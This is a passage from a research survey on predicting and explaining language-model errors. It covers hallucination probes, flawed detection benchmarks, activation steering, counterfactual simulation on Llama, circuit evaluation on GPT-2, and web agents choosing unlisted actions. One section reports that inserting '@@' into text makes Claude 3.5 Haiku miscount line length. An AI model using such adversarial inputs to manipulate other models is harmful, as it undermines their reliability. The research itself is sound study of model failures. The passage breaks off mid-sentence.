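| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
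| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The sorting rule may exaggerate the contrast, because it selects errors that depend on the name even more than the average correct answer does. This selection also produces the match in attention, as Cheang and colleagues acknowledge. Their tests on the name and the last token did not use the sorting rule directly, and the results agree with it.

Association-driven errors are most common for popular subjects, which users are likely to ask about. For the least popular third of subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, 94% of Llama's answers were detached inventions and 1% were association-driven errors. For the most popular third, 34% were detached inventions and 14% were association-driven errors, so almost three in ten errors were the kind that probes miss. This is consistent with the misfire that Anthropic traced in Claude's refusal circuit,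 where a familiar name was enough to make the model start answering.

It is also hard to train a model to decline questions that lead to association-driven errors. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline 1,000 questions that had produced detached inventions, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. The same training on questions that had produced association-driven errors raised the rate for new questions of that kind to only 33%.

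### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Some published results for error detectors are much better than these. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, argue that many of these results reflect how researchers built the tests. They compared 22 detection methods on six sets of examples. In four of the sets, the test supplies a correct and a false answer as part of the prompt instead of having the model write its own, and the two answers often differ in wording. On one of these sets, HaluEval, a score that only compares the words of the two answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using a language model.

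Hussain and Kantarcioglu also built their own probe, DRIFT, which uses changes in activations between upper layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but 0.62 when the model generated its own answers to the same questions.

The other two sets contain freely written answers. On HaluBench, DRIFT and a simple 2023 probe called SAPLMA both scored 0.91. Five well-known methods that don't learn from labelled errors scored between 0.31 and 0.67. The comparison of wording scored 0.77 here too, so the best probes' real advantage is closer to 0.14 than to their 0.41 lead over guessing. RAGTruth tests whether answers are faithful to documents the model has been given, and both probes did slightly worse than guessing on it. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that all methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on this set, but their results table includes a 0.39 and a 0.78. The 0.78 is from a method that compares activations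 across ten sampled answers. If that figure is right, errors on this set are easier to detect than they conclude.

DRIFT did not transfer well either. In a separate test, a DRIFT probe trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 there but 0.52 on both the medical questions and RAGTruth. Simhi and colleagues got better transfer across a smaller change, using the same model and question set but a different type of introduction. A probe trained on errors under one type lost less than five percentage points on another.

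Cheang and colleagues, and Miftakhova and Zaytsev, judged what the model itself wrote, which avoids the problem of supplied answers. Their lower scores are probably the better guide to how well a probe would work in practice.

### Reading a signal without fixing the answer

A probe can find a direction in the activations that separates right answers from wrong ones, but pushing the activations along it may not correct the wrong answers. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detection Without Correction* on seven models with up to 7 billion parameters, using 500 TriviaQA questions. They added the probe's direction to the activations just before the answer began, at three strengths towards right answers and three towards wrong ones, and no wrong answer became correct in any model.

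Their probes were also weaker than ordinary confidence scores in the five larger models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.75 for the average token probability. The probe's advantage is that it works before the answer starts, although its AUROC at that point was only 0.63.

Simhi and colleagues got better results from pushing activations. They corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on facts the model knew and 5% to 7% of those on facts it did not seem to know. Whether the model has the fact clearly matters, since pushing activations can't supply a missing one, and Roy and colleagues did not separate the two groups. But that can't explain why Roy and colleagues corrected no errors at all, because Simhi and colleagues corrected some in both groups. The method probably matters too, since Simhi and colleagues changed 48 attention heads chosen for how well they separated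 right from wrong answers, while Roy and colleagues changed one layer at one position.

A direction can therefore predict errors well without being a way to prevent them. The sign-matching heads in the bracket networks also predicted a behaviour they did not produce.

### Flagging the riskiest tenth

A modest warning can still be useful when a system can check only some of its inputs. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged prompts given to five language models by deleting words, replacing them, scrambling their spelling or inserting irrelevant sentences. The models often answered correctly anyway. Garg and Beck trained a probe to predict when a model would fail to answer correctly, using only the activations at the prompt's last token after the first layer. For each model, the probe's average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.80.

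They then flagged the 10% of inputs with the highest predicted risk. Depending on the model, 58% to 77% of the flagged inputs did fail, and these made up 16% to 33% of all failures. To illustrate with round numbers within these ranges, suppose a model receives 1,000 damaged prompts and fails on 350.

| | Model fails | Model succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 280 | 620 | 900 |
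| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

Of the flagged answers, 70% are wrong, twice the 35% expected from random flagging. The flag catches only 70 of the 350 failures, or 20%, and about 31% of the unflagged answers are also wrong.

Part of the shortfall comes from the limit of 100 flags, since even a perfect score could have caught only 100 of the 350 failures, or 29%. The operator could flag more prompts, but that would produce more false alarms. If the scores for failures and successes follow two bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.78 the operator would have to flag about 540 of the 1,000 prompts to catch 80% of the failures, and about 260 of those flags would be false alarms.

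The probe may also be detecting how damaged a prompt is, rather than whether the model will fail. Garg and Beck combined prompts with 10% to 100% of the relevant text damaged, and accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased. Other probes could tell damaged prompts from clean ones almost perfectly, so the failure probe could do fairly well just by estimating the damage. Garg and Beck ruled this out in small networks that they trained on number sequences, by comparing only inputs with the same amount of damage. In those networks, they predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.95 from how far the activations had moved from those for the clean input, but this method can't be used in practice because the clean input isn't available.

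To the extent that the probe detects damage, it points to a failure region people can already describe, such as reading questions with half the words deleted, and a spelling checker might give much of the same warning. If it also detects something else, it can predict that a particular prompt will fail without showing why, or which other prompts will. The 100 flagged prompts would point to a failure region only if someone found out what they have in common. Cheang and colleagues did something similar for the probes themselves. They worked out that the probes respond to recall, so they could predict that a probe will miss errors on questions about well-known subjects with a strong but false association.

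## Predicting errors from a known mechanism

A probe learns to spot errors from a model's past right and wrong answers, even if nobody knows how the model does the task. Researchers who know the mechanism behind the model's right answers can also check whether the model uses it on a new input, or look for inputs that should disrupt it.

### Checking a price against two limits

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) worked out how Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, solves a simple price task. They gave the model a price range, such as $1.30 to $8.55, and told it to say yes if an item's price fell within the range and no otherwise.

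Several algorithms give the right answer every time. Alpaca could check the price against each limit and say yes if it passes both checks, or it could find the midpoint of the range and say yes if the price is within half the range's width of the midpoint. The answers alone can't show which algorithm Alpaca uses, so Wu and colleagues used a method called an interchange intervention. They ran Alpaca on two prompts, replaced part of the activations from one with the matching part from the other, and compared the new answer with the one each algorithm gives after the same swap.

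Suppose one prompt gives a price of 7 dollars and a range from 2 to 5 dollars. The price passes the lower check but fails the upper one, so the answer is no. Another prompt gives a price of 4 dollars and a range from 3 to 9 dollars, and the price passes both checks. If the swapped activations hold the result of the upper check, moving them from the second prompt into the first should change the answer to the first prompt from no to yes.

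For the algorithms that check limits, Alpaca's answers after a swap matched the expected ones about 85% of the time, the same as its accuracy on the task. For the midpoint algorithm, and for one that stores the whole range as a single unit, the best match was about 72%, while swapping randomly chosen directions gave about 60%. Wu and colleagues left out ranges narrower than $2.50 or wider than $7.50 because Alpaca made errors there, so their result describes how Alpaca does the task when it does it well.

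### Transplanting a check into a familiar prompt

Huang and colleagues used the two checks to predict errors in Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They wanted features that the model relies on for its answers, unlike the bracket heads that signalled a rule without producing it. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, assumes that a model which reliably answers one kind of question does so by a systematic procedure. If the model stops following that procedure on a new prompt, its answer is less likely to be right. For the price task, the method has five steps:

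1. Collect prompts with dollar prices that the model answers correctly. These are the verified prompts.
2. Find the directions in the activations that carry each check. A search over 10,000 pairs of verified prompts adjusts the directions until swapping them changes the answers as the algorithm predicts. In Llama, the lower check was in layers 8 to 10 and the upper check in layers 11 and 12, at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price.
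3. Run the model on a new prompt, such as one with prices in pounds, and record its activations and its answer.
4. Transplant one check from the new prompt into a verified prompt and leave everything else in the verified prompt as it was.
5. See whether the model now gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Repeat this with k verified prompts.

If h_verified and h_new are the activations for the two prompts, the transplant in step 4 produces

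h_mixed = h_verified + Π (h_new − h_verified)

where Π is a matrix that keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the check's directions. The score for the new prompt is the share of transplants that work as expected:

score = (1/k) Σ_i [answer_i = expected_i]

The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. An error is more likely when the score is low. Averaging over many verified prompts reduces the influence of everything in them except the check.

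Suppose that the new prompt asks whether an item at £8 costs between £5 and £12, and the model says yes. If it followed the algorithm, the price passed both checks. The transplants should then have these effects:

| Verified prompt | Original answer | Transplanted check | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is 7 dollars between 10 and 15? | No, too low | Lower limit | Yes |
| Is 9 dollars between 3 and 6? | No, too high | Upper limit | Yes |

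If nearly all the answers change to yes, the model apparently made the same two checks in pounds that it makes in dollars. If they stay at no, a different mechanism probably produced its yes to the new prompt, and the method flags that answer.

To know which answer to expect, the forecaster needs a value for the check in the new prompt. Huang and colleagues write that this value can come from the prompt or from the model's answer. Working it out from the prompt amounts to solving the task, since anyone who knows that £8 is above £5 and below £12 already knows the right answer. Inferring it from the model's answer avoids this but can miss errors. If the lower check wrongly came out positive for an item at £3, the model would answer yes, the transplants would also produce yes, and the wrong answer would get a high score.

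### Results on changed prompts

Besides the price task, Huang and colleagues tested the method on four others:

- picking out the name that occurs only once in a sentence about two people
- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark with 57 subjects
- obeying an instruction to show no knowledge of the Harry Potter books when asked which book a passage comes from

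They changed each task's prompts in two ways that should not matter, such as adding typos, and chose changes that lowered Llama's accuracy. They tested every method on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives the AUROC for six of the ten changes. For confidence, it shows only the best result from four ways of calculating confidence.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe on the prompt's last token | Counterfactual simulation |
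|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Name that occurs once, names in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Country of a city, misleading examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, options labelled Alpha to Delta | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.765 |
| MMLU, extra option "The correct answer is A" | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

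Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes. Its average AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.72 for the best earlier method. Huang and colleagues report this as a 13.84% improvement, but the figure is a difference in percentage points. Picking the best earlier method separately for each change would have given an average of 0.80, but knowing which one to pick would have required labelled answers to the changed prompts.

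On prompts with dollar prices, the probe on the last token had an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. When the currency symbol changed, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.627. A probe trained on the activations that carry the checks reached only 0.693, so most of counterfactual simulation's advantage came from doing the transplants rather than from knowing which activations to use. Llama answers the price questions in free text, and counterfactual simulation scored 0.856 when Huang and colleagues compared the final yes or no, but only 0.624 when they compared the replies token by token.

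Llama still answered 91% of the prompts with the different symbol correctly, so about 90 answers in 1,000 would be wrong. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of those errors would cause about 230 false alarms using counterfactual simulation and about 590 using confidence.

In the city task, each prompt started with two worked examples from one country and then asked about a city somewhere else. Llama got 89% of the answers right when the examples came from Vietnam and 72% when they came from Suriname. With the more misleading Suriname prompts, the AUROC of the best version of confidence fell from 0.933 to 0.739, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

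The method gained little on MMLU. With the usual option letters, its AUROC was 0.785, below the 0.810 for confidence. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because questions on subjects such as international law and abstract algebra share only the multiple-choice format. The known mechanism covers the choice of a position in the list of options, but not the legal or mathematical reasoning that should come before it. Even so, the format itself can cause an error. On a conference poster, Huang and colleagues show an algebra question that Llama answers correctly with "B" (the number 4), but incorrectly with "Delta" (the number 6) when the labels are changed to words.

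Locating a mechanism more accurately helped predict errors. On familiar prompts, the more often swapping a direction changed the answer as expected, the better that direction predicted errors, until the swaps worked almost every time. But some directions in early layers strongly affected the answer and still predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model easily computes the variables these directions encode, whether or not its final answer is right.

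Counterfactual simulation needs no examples of wrong answers, which is useful when errors are rare. But someone has to propose the algorithm, and every prediction requires k extra runs of the model. Huang and colleagues did not try it on a 70-billion-parameter model because they lacked the computing power.

The score is also available only after Llama has read the new prompt and answered it. It therefore warns about one case and doesn't describe a set of inputs on which Llama often fails. The prompt changes do describe such sets, but Huang and colleagues selected them by measuring Llama's accuracy. The two-check algorithm gave them no reason to expect a different currency symbol to cause errors.

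### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

A known mechanism can also suggest an input that will cause an error before anyone tries it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Many documents in its training data, such as emails and source code, have lines of limited width. To continue such a document, a model has to predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit. This is hard because the model receives text as tokens rather than characters.

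The main example has lines of up to 50 characters and stops after "element with atomic number 13, also called". This unfinished line has 42 characters, and adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to 46 characters.

Claude makes this decision in four stages:

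1. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters since the last line break.
2. Similar heads estimate the width of earlier lines from the number of characters between one line break and the next.
3. Other heads, called boundary heads, compare the count with the width. Each one attends most strongly to the last line break when the count is a certain distance below the width. Several heads with different distances together give a good estimate of the characters left.
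4. Later layers compare this estimate with the length of the likely next word. In the example, 8 characters are left and "aluminum" needs 9 with its space, so the model predicts a line break.

The counting heads in the first stage use the last line break as a reference point. At the start of a line, a counting head puts all its attention on the line break. Further along, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. One head stays on the line break for about four tokens, while its output indicates a count of roughly 5 to 20 characters. Once it no longer attends to the line break, its output indicates about 40, adjusted for the length of the tokens it attends to. Other heads shift their attention at different points. Five heads in the first layer together account for 93% of the variation in the count, and 11 heads in the first two layers account for 97%.

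Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether Claude uses this count. Removing the directions that carry it made predictions of line breaks much worse but had little effect on other predictions. They then replaced the activations at the end of the example, where the count was 42 characters, with the average activations for other counts. This changed whether the model predicted a line break.

### An illusion made with two characters

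Gurnee and colleagues looked at what the counting heads do in a wider range of text to see whether they could make the model miscount. In git diffs, which list changes to computer code, some heads that normally attend to the previous line break attended to the string `@@` instead. This string marks the start of a description of a change, where it can make sense to restart the count.

They then inserted `@@` into the aluminum text, where it has no such purpose, without changing the length of the line. The model had given the line break a probability of 79%, and the insertion disrupted this prediction. The counting heads now divided their attention between the line break and `@@`. A head that counts from `@@` misses the characters before it, so its estimate of the line's length is too low and the next word appears to fit.

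They found the same effect when they asked Claude directly which of two lines was shorter. Putting `@@` in the longer line could make Claude choose that line as the shorter one, regardless of the order of the options. But if the text after `@@` was alone longer than the other line, Claude chose the other line, as expected if it counts mainly from `@@`.

To find out how specific the effect was, Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs moderately lowered the probability of a line break, but a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. A few pairs disrupted the prediction substantially, mostly ones related to code or used as separators, such as `>>`, `}}` and `||`. The more a pair drew the heads' attention away from the line break, the more it tended to lower the probability of another.

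This correlation fits the proposed mechanism, but it isn't a forecast, because the researchers measured the distraction by running the model on the altered text. Another possible explanation is that strings from code make Claude treat the passage as code, which separately changes both the heads' attention and the prediction. Forcing the heads' attention back onto the line break, and checking whether the model again predicts a line break, would help to decide between the two explanations.

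Gurnee and colleagues knew from the mechanism which heads to examine and why diverting their attention should spoil the count, but not that `@@` would do this. They found that string by looking at where the heads attend in other text, and the other disruptive strings by trying 180 pairs. Someone who knew nothing about the heads could have found all of these strings by inserting pairs of characters and watching the probability of a line break, but would have had less reason to try it and no explanation of the results.

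The illusion comes close to an advance prediction that the model will fail on a particular kind of input, ordinary text with limited line width that contains `@@`. To confirm this, researchers would have to insert the string into many texts and compare the error rates with and without it. Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated the effect on individual examples and did not report such rates.

A forecaster could also use the mechanism to predict where more ordinary errors should occur. Probes that read the character count from an early layer are typically off by about 5 characters, although the estimate becomes more precise in later layers. Claude should therefore misplace line breaks most often when the next word fits, or fails to fit, by only a few characters. Knowing the precision of the count could help the forecaster estimate how small that margin must be for errors to become likely, which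 is more specific than the obvious guess that close calls are harder.

It is unclear whether the illusion works on other models. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), T-Tech looked for the same kind of count in models whose weights anyone can download. With lines of 150 characters, Google's Gemma 2 9B correctly predicted 78% of line breaks, while the largest version of OpenAI's much older GPT-2 predicted only 20%. Probes could read the position in the line from the better models' activations, but from later layers than in Claude. T-Tech did not test the illusion. Even a model that counts in much the same way might be unaffected by `@@`, because the effect depends on what else its counting heads have learned to do.

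### Warnings about answers and ideas for new inputs

The two experiments used knowledge of a mechanism for different purposes:

| | Counterfactual simulation | The `@@` illusion |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Whether one particular answer is right | A change to the text that causes errors |
| Moment | After the model has answered | Before the model reads the changed text |
| Knowledge needed | One or two variables and where the model stores them | How many heads work together, and where they attend in other text |
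| Work for each new input | k extra runs of the model | None, once researchers have found the string |
| Evidence | Hundreds of answers for each of ten changes | Individual examples and 180 character pairs |

Huang and colleagues could take their algorithms from earlier research. A partial account of the task was often enough, because they needed to know what a successful run looks like but not everything that might prevent one. Gurnee and colleagues had to do much more. Their first attempt, with probes and transplanted activations, made little progress because they didn't know which quantities the model represents. They succeeded after using a dictionary of 10 million features to find those quantities, and they describe the counting stage as the most complicated mechanism they studied. Their detailed knowledge also let them correctly predict, after finding one boundary head, that there would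 be others, although that was a prediction about the model's structure and not about its errors.

Both teams chose tasks that their models do well. Gurnee and colleagues recommend this because a model that performs a task consistently is more likely to have a clear mechanism for it. But researchers then tend to understand a model best where it makes few errors. Of Huang and colleagues' five tasks, Llama made the most errors on MMLU, where its accuracy was 65%. They also had perhaps the least complete mechanism for MMLU, and knowing the mechanism helped least on that task.

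## Explanations that reproduce successes but miss errors

Researchers usually judge a circuit by how well it matches the model on average. If the model is nearly always right, a circuit can score very well without reproducing any of the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2026) therefore scored circuits separately on the prompts a model gets right and those it gets wrong.

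In Zhang and colleagues' main task, GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has to name the recipient in a sentence such as "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", where the right answer is "Sara". They compared only the model's scores for the two names, and GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher score on 884 of 100,000 prompts.

In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand how the model does this task, using 26 of its 144 attention heads. In outline, their circuit has three steps:

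1. Some heads detect that one name, "Courtney", occurs twice.
2. Inhibition heads use this information to keep later heads from choosing the repeated name.
3. Name-mover heads copy the other name, "Sara", into the answer.

To run a circuit on its own, Zhang and colleagues replaced the signals from outside it with their averages over prompts that contain three different names. This is called mean ablation. The usual score for the result is

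faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

where m is the average lead of the right name over the wrong one, and "empty" means that nothing of the circuit is left. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 favours the right name as strongly as the model does, on average. Zhang and colleagues added two measures:

agreement on correct answers = P(circuit gives the model's answer | model is right)

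error agreement = P(circuit gives the model's answer | model is wrong)

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement on correct answers | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand, 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, 256 to 268 connections | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Here, the automatic search methods ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning searched for circuits that would match all of GPT-2's output probabilities, including those behind its mistakes. All four circuits reproduce fewer than half of GPT-2's errors. A coin flip between the two names would reproduce half, so the circuits tend to give the right name where GPT-2 gives the wrong one. The two circuits with a faithfulness above 1 favour the right name more strongly than GPT-2 does, and they reproduce the fewest errors. A circuit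 that always named the recipient would agree with GPT-2 on 99.1% of all prompts but reproduce none of its errors.

### Rare errors and close calls

The circuits may miss errors because the searches included too few of them. Only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used to find these circuits produced errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On 100,000 prompts, the new circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors but about 7,600 fewer correct answers. A search on 500 different errors and 500 correct answers gave similar results, with 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on correct answers.

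The rarity of errors can't be the whole explanation, though. Gemma 2 2B got 38% of the search examples wrong on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

Circuits might also miss errors because these are close calls, which a slightly inaccurate circuit would easily flip. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers for which the model's top two scores were equally far apart. The circuit found by hand still matched 94.9% of these correct answers, compared with 14.8% of the errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, however, close calls accounted for the whole difference in agreement. A circuit with 2% of the connections matched 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the close ones, which is less than the 54.9% of errors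 it matched.

A small gap can also mean that the circuit is worse at reproducing correct answers. In one task, a small model completes the description of a Python function with the name of the next argument. Under mean ablation, a circuit of eight heads matched 77.1% of the model's correct answers and 35.8% of its wrong ones. When Zhang and colleagues then used signals from individual prompts instead of averages (resample ablation), the gap shrank from 41 to 8 percentage points, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell to 47.2%.

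An EAP-IG circuit for the same task matched more of the errors (69.4%) than of the correct answers (65.6%). When Zhang and colleagues replaced the signals from the rest of the model with constants tuned to match the model's output, the same circuit matched 89.9% of the correct answers and 60.0% of the errors. The share of errors a circuit matches therefore depends on these replacement values as well as on the circuit.

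### Restoring the missing heads

To find out what the hand-made circuit lacked, Zhang and colleagues searched for heads that would raise its error agreement without losing many correct answers. They restored 63 outputs, each from one head at one position in the sentence. On 26,000 new prompts, error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure raised error agreement to at most 41.3%. Shifting every answer towards the repeated name raised it to 20.4%, with the same loss of correct answers.

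The extended circuit would still predict GPT-2's errors poorly. It reproduces 169 of the 225 errors, but it also gives the wrong name on about 276 prompts that GPT-2 gets right, so GPT-2 is wrong on only 38% of the prompts where the circuit is wrong. Running GPT-2 itself would be easier and would identify the errors exactly. The extension is useful because it lets researchers trace how a wrong answer comes about.

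On the prompt about the hospital, GPT-2 answers "Courtney". The original circuit answers "Sara", and the extended circuit reproduces the mistake as follows:

1. The restored heads pass on information from the object, "bone".
2. This information changes what the inhibition heads read at the second "Courtney".
3. Because of the changed signal, the name-mover heads attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

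The original circuit leaves out the first step. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation on all 137 errors that the extension newly reproduced. Transplanting only the changed inhibition signal into the original circuit produced the wrong name in 120 of them. Replacing the object's information with that from the word "snack" restored the right name in 107. When they repeated this with the inhibition heads' output held fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared, so the object acts largely, but not only, through these heads. It is unclear which property of the object matters.

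uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, had found an earlier sign that objects matter. They looked for prompts on which the same circuit's output differed most from GPT-2's, and many of these involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. They suspected that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such sentences.

These findings suggest that GPT-2 may fail more often on sentences about particular objects. To test this, researchers could rank objects by how much they weaken the inhibition, then compare GPT-2's error rates on new sentences about objects from the top and bottom of the list.

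### What averaging leaves out

Most circuit searches estimate how much each connection e matters on each prompt x_i, and then average over the n prompts:

s(e) = (1/n) Σ_i s(e; x_i)

Suppose one connection shifts the gap between two names' scores by 0.1 on every prompt, while another shifts it by 3 on 1% of prompts and does nothing on the rest. Their average effects are 0.1 and 0.03, so a search that selects connections by average effect may keep the first and drop the second, although only the second can reverse a clear preference. Dropping the second also barely changes the faithfulness score, which is itself an average.

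Averaging can also make separate mechanisms look like one. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for a circuit on a mixture of two tasks, adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. A high score on the mixture therefore didn't mean the model had one mechanism for both tasks.

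The same can happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as questions about the first or the eighth object in the list. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. A circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. If a model's errors have several causes, each affecting a few prompts, a search could miss most of those causes even when errors are common overall, as they were for Gemma.

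But two circuits can contain different connections and do the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence, using words of different frequencies. The circuits differed, but they largely worked on each other's inputs, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. So the failures to transfer in Rai and colleagues' experiment are better evidence of separate mechanisms than differences in connections are.

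Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples by which connections matter for them, then finding a circuit for each group. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address the related problem that changing a few examples can change the circuit. They repeat the search on many random subsets of the examples and keep only the components that the search consistently selects. Their circuits are smaller and work better on unfamiliar pictures. But this method would probably discard a component that matters for only a few errors, so making a circuit more stable could make it worse at explaining rare mistakes.

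### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Better search methods won't solve the problem if faithfulness scores are unreliable. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on the error study, compared pairs of equally large circuits from four search methods. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the model's, then checked how often it gave the model's answer on new prompts, including when the model was wrong. (For one task, they checked only whether the answer was correct.) In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit with the better score did worse on the new prompts.

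Most of these mistakes were small. The circuit with the better score was worse by only one or two percentage points on average, and some disagreement is natural because matching probabilities and matching answers are different goals. The gap can be much larger when researchers replace the missing signals with zeros. For a task about comparing years, Geng and colleagues made alternative circuits by editing a known one. With zeros, the worse circuit got the better score in 53% of pairs, and it was worse by an average of 26 points.

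Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call context distortion. Replacing signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it, so a circuit may score well because it still works with the replacements. They selected 100 pairs of circuits that the score had consistently ranked wrongly and put back some of the model's original signals. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, and the reversal held on new prompts. They tried up to 50 selections of signals per pair, so the result shows that the replacements can cause a wrong ranking, but not how often they do. Their test of which circuit was better also relies on replaced signals, so it may be distorted in the same way.

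### Circuits that do rank errors

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) got more encouraging results by changing the model. The method repeatedly removes the least important connections, then trains a small set of added weights so that the remaining circuit reproduces the original model's outputs. The final circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unmodified models.

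Senthil Kumar then used each circuit's margin, which is how far the right answer scores above the alternatives, to predict the original model's errors. The tasks were choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and continuing a repeated pattern. Across 11 combinations of task and model, the condensed circuits had a median AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for equally large circuits from the unmodified models, and did better in 10 of the 11.

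Larger circuits from the unmodified models did better still, with a median of 0.981. But in four of the 11 cases, the selected circuit contained every connection in the model and, as expected, scored perfectly. The median of the other seven is 0.931.

These results are compatible with the low error agreement in GPT-2, since ranking errors is easier than reproducing them. A circuit that always gives the right answer has an error agreement of zero, but if its margin is smallest on exactly the prompts that the model gets wrong, its AUROC is 1. The tasks also differ. The models made errors on 5% to 37% of the prompts, and Senthil Kumar left out the recipient task because it produced too few errors. The condensed circuits were also trained to imitate the original model's outputs, so they may have learned its errors without preserving what caused them. Calculating the margin requires the right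 answer, so this method can test an explanation but can't be used to warn of errors in practice.

### Simplified explanations on unfamiliar inputs

An explanation that matches a model on familiar inputs may stop matching it under distribution shift. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the signals that determine where the second layer attends from 32 dimensions to as few as four. On familiar bracket patterns, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so anyone relying on the simplified model would have predicted failures that don't occur.

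Another simplification led to the opposite mistake. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to the position that already received the most attention. This version matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, so a forecaster relying on it would have missed some of the original's failures.

When the signals were reduced to eight dimensions, the simplified model made errors similar to the original's at familiar nesting depths, often attending to a bracket two levels too high or too low. Beyond ten levels, the two models made different errors. The simplification could therefore help explain mistakes at familiar depths, but not at the greater depths where a forecast would have been most useful.

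Simplification keeps whatever varies most in the activations, which isn't always what the model needs on harder inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that represents an easy and a hard feature. Two dimensions were enough to decode the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four dimensions.

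Friedman and colleagues also found this effect in models they trained to continue Java code. Versions with simplified attention heads matched the original models less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. In the worst case, simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% for Java and 61% for an unfamiliar language. Agreement did not drop in this way on Java code with deeper nesting, so not every shift in the data makes a simplified explanation less accurate.

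### Web agents that invent page elements

Explaining errors is even harder when a model acts in a changing environment. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a web agent, a language model that carries out tasks on live websites. At every step, they gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a list of available actions, yet 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, when it had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't listed, although it could have clicked the "Shop" link.

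A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these invented actions with an AUROC of 0.80, before the model had written anything. Shifting the activations along a probe's direction at a slightly later point corrected 85% of the invented actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into invented ones. At these rates, the number of invented actions per 1,000 would fall from 326 to about 96. However, an action that exists on the page may still be wrong for the task.

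Aghzal and colleagues had much less success in finding the mechanism:

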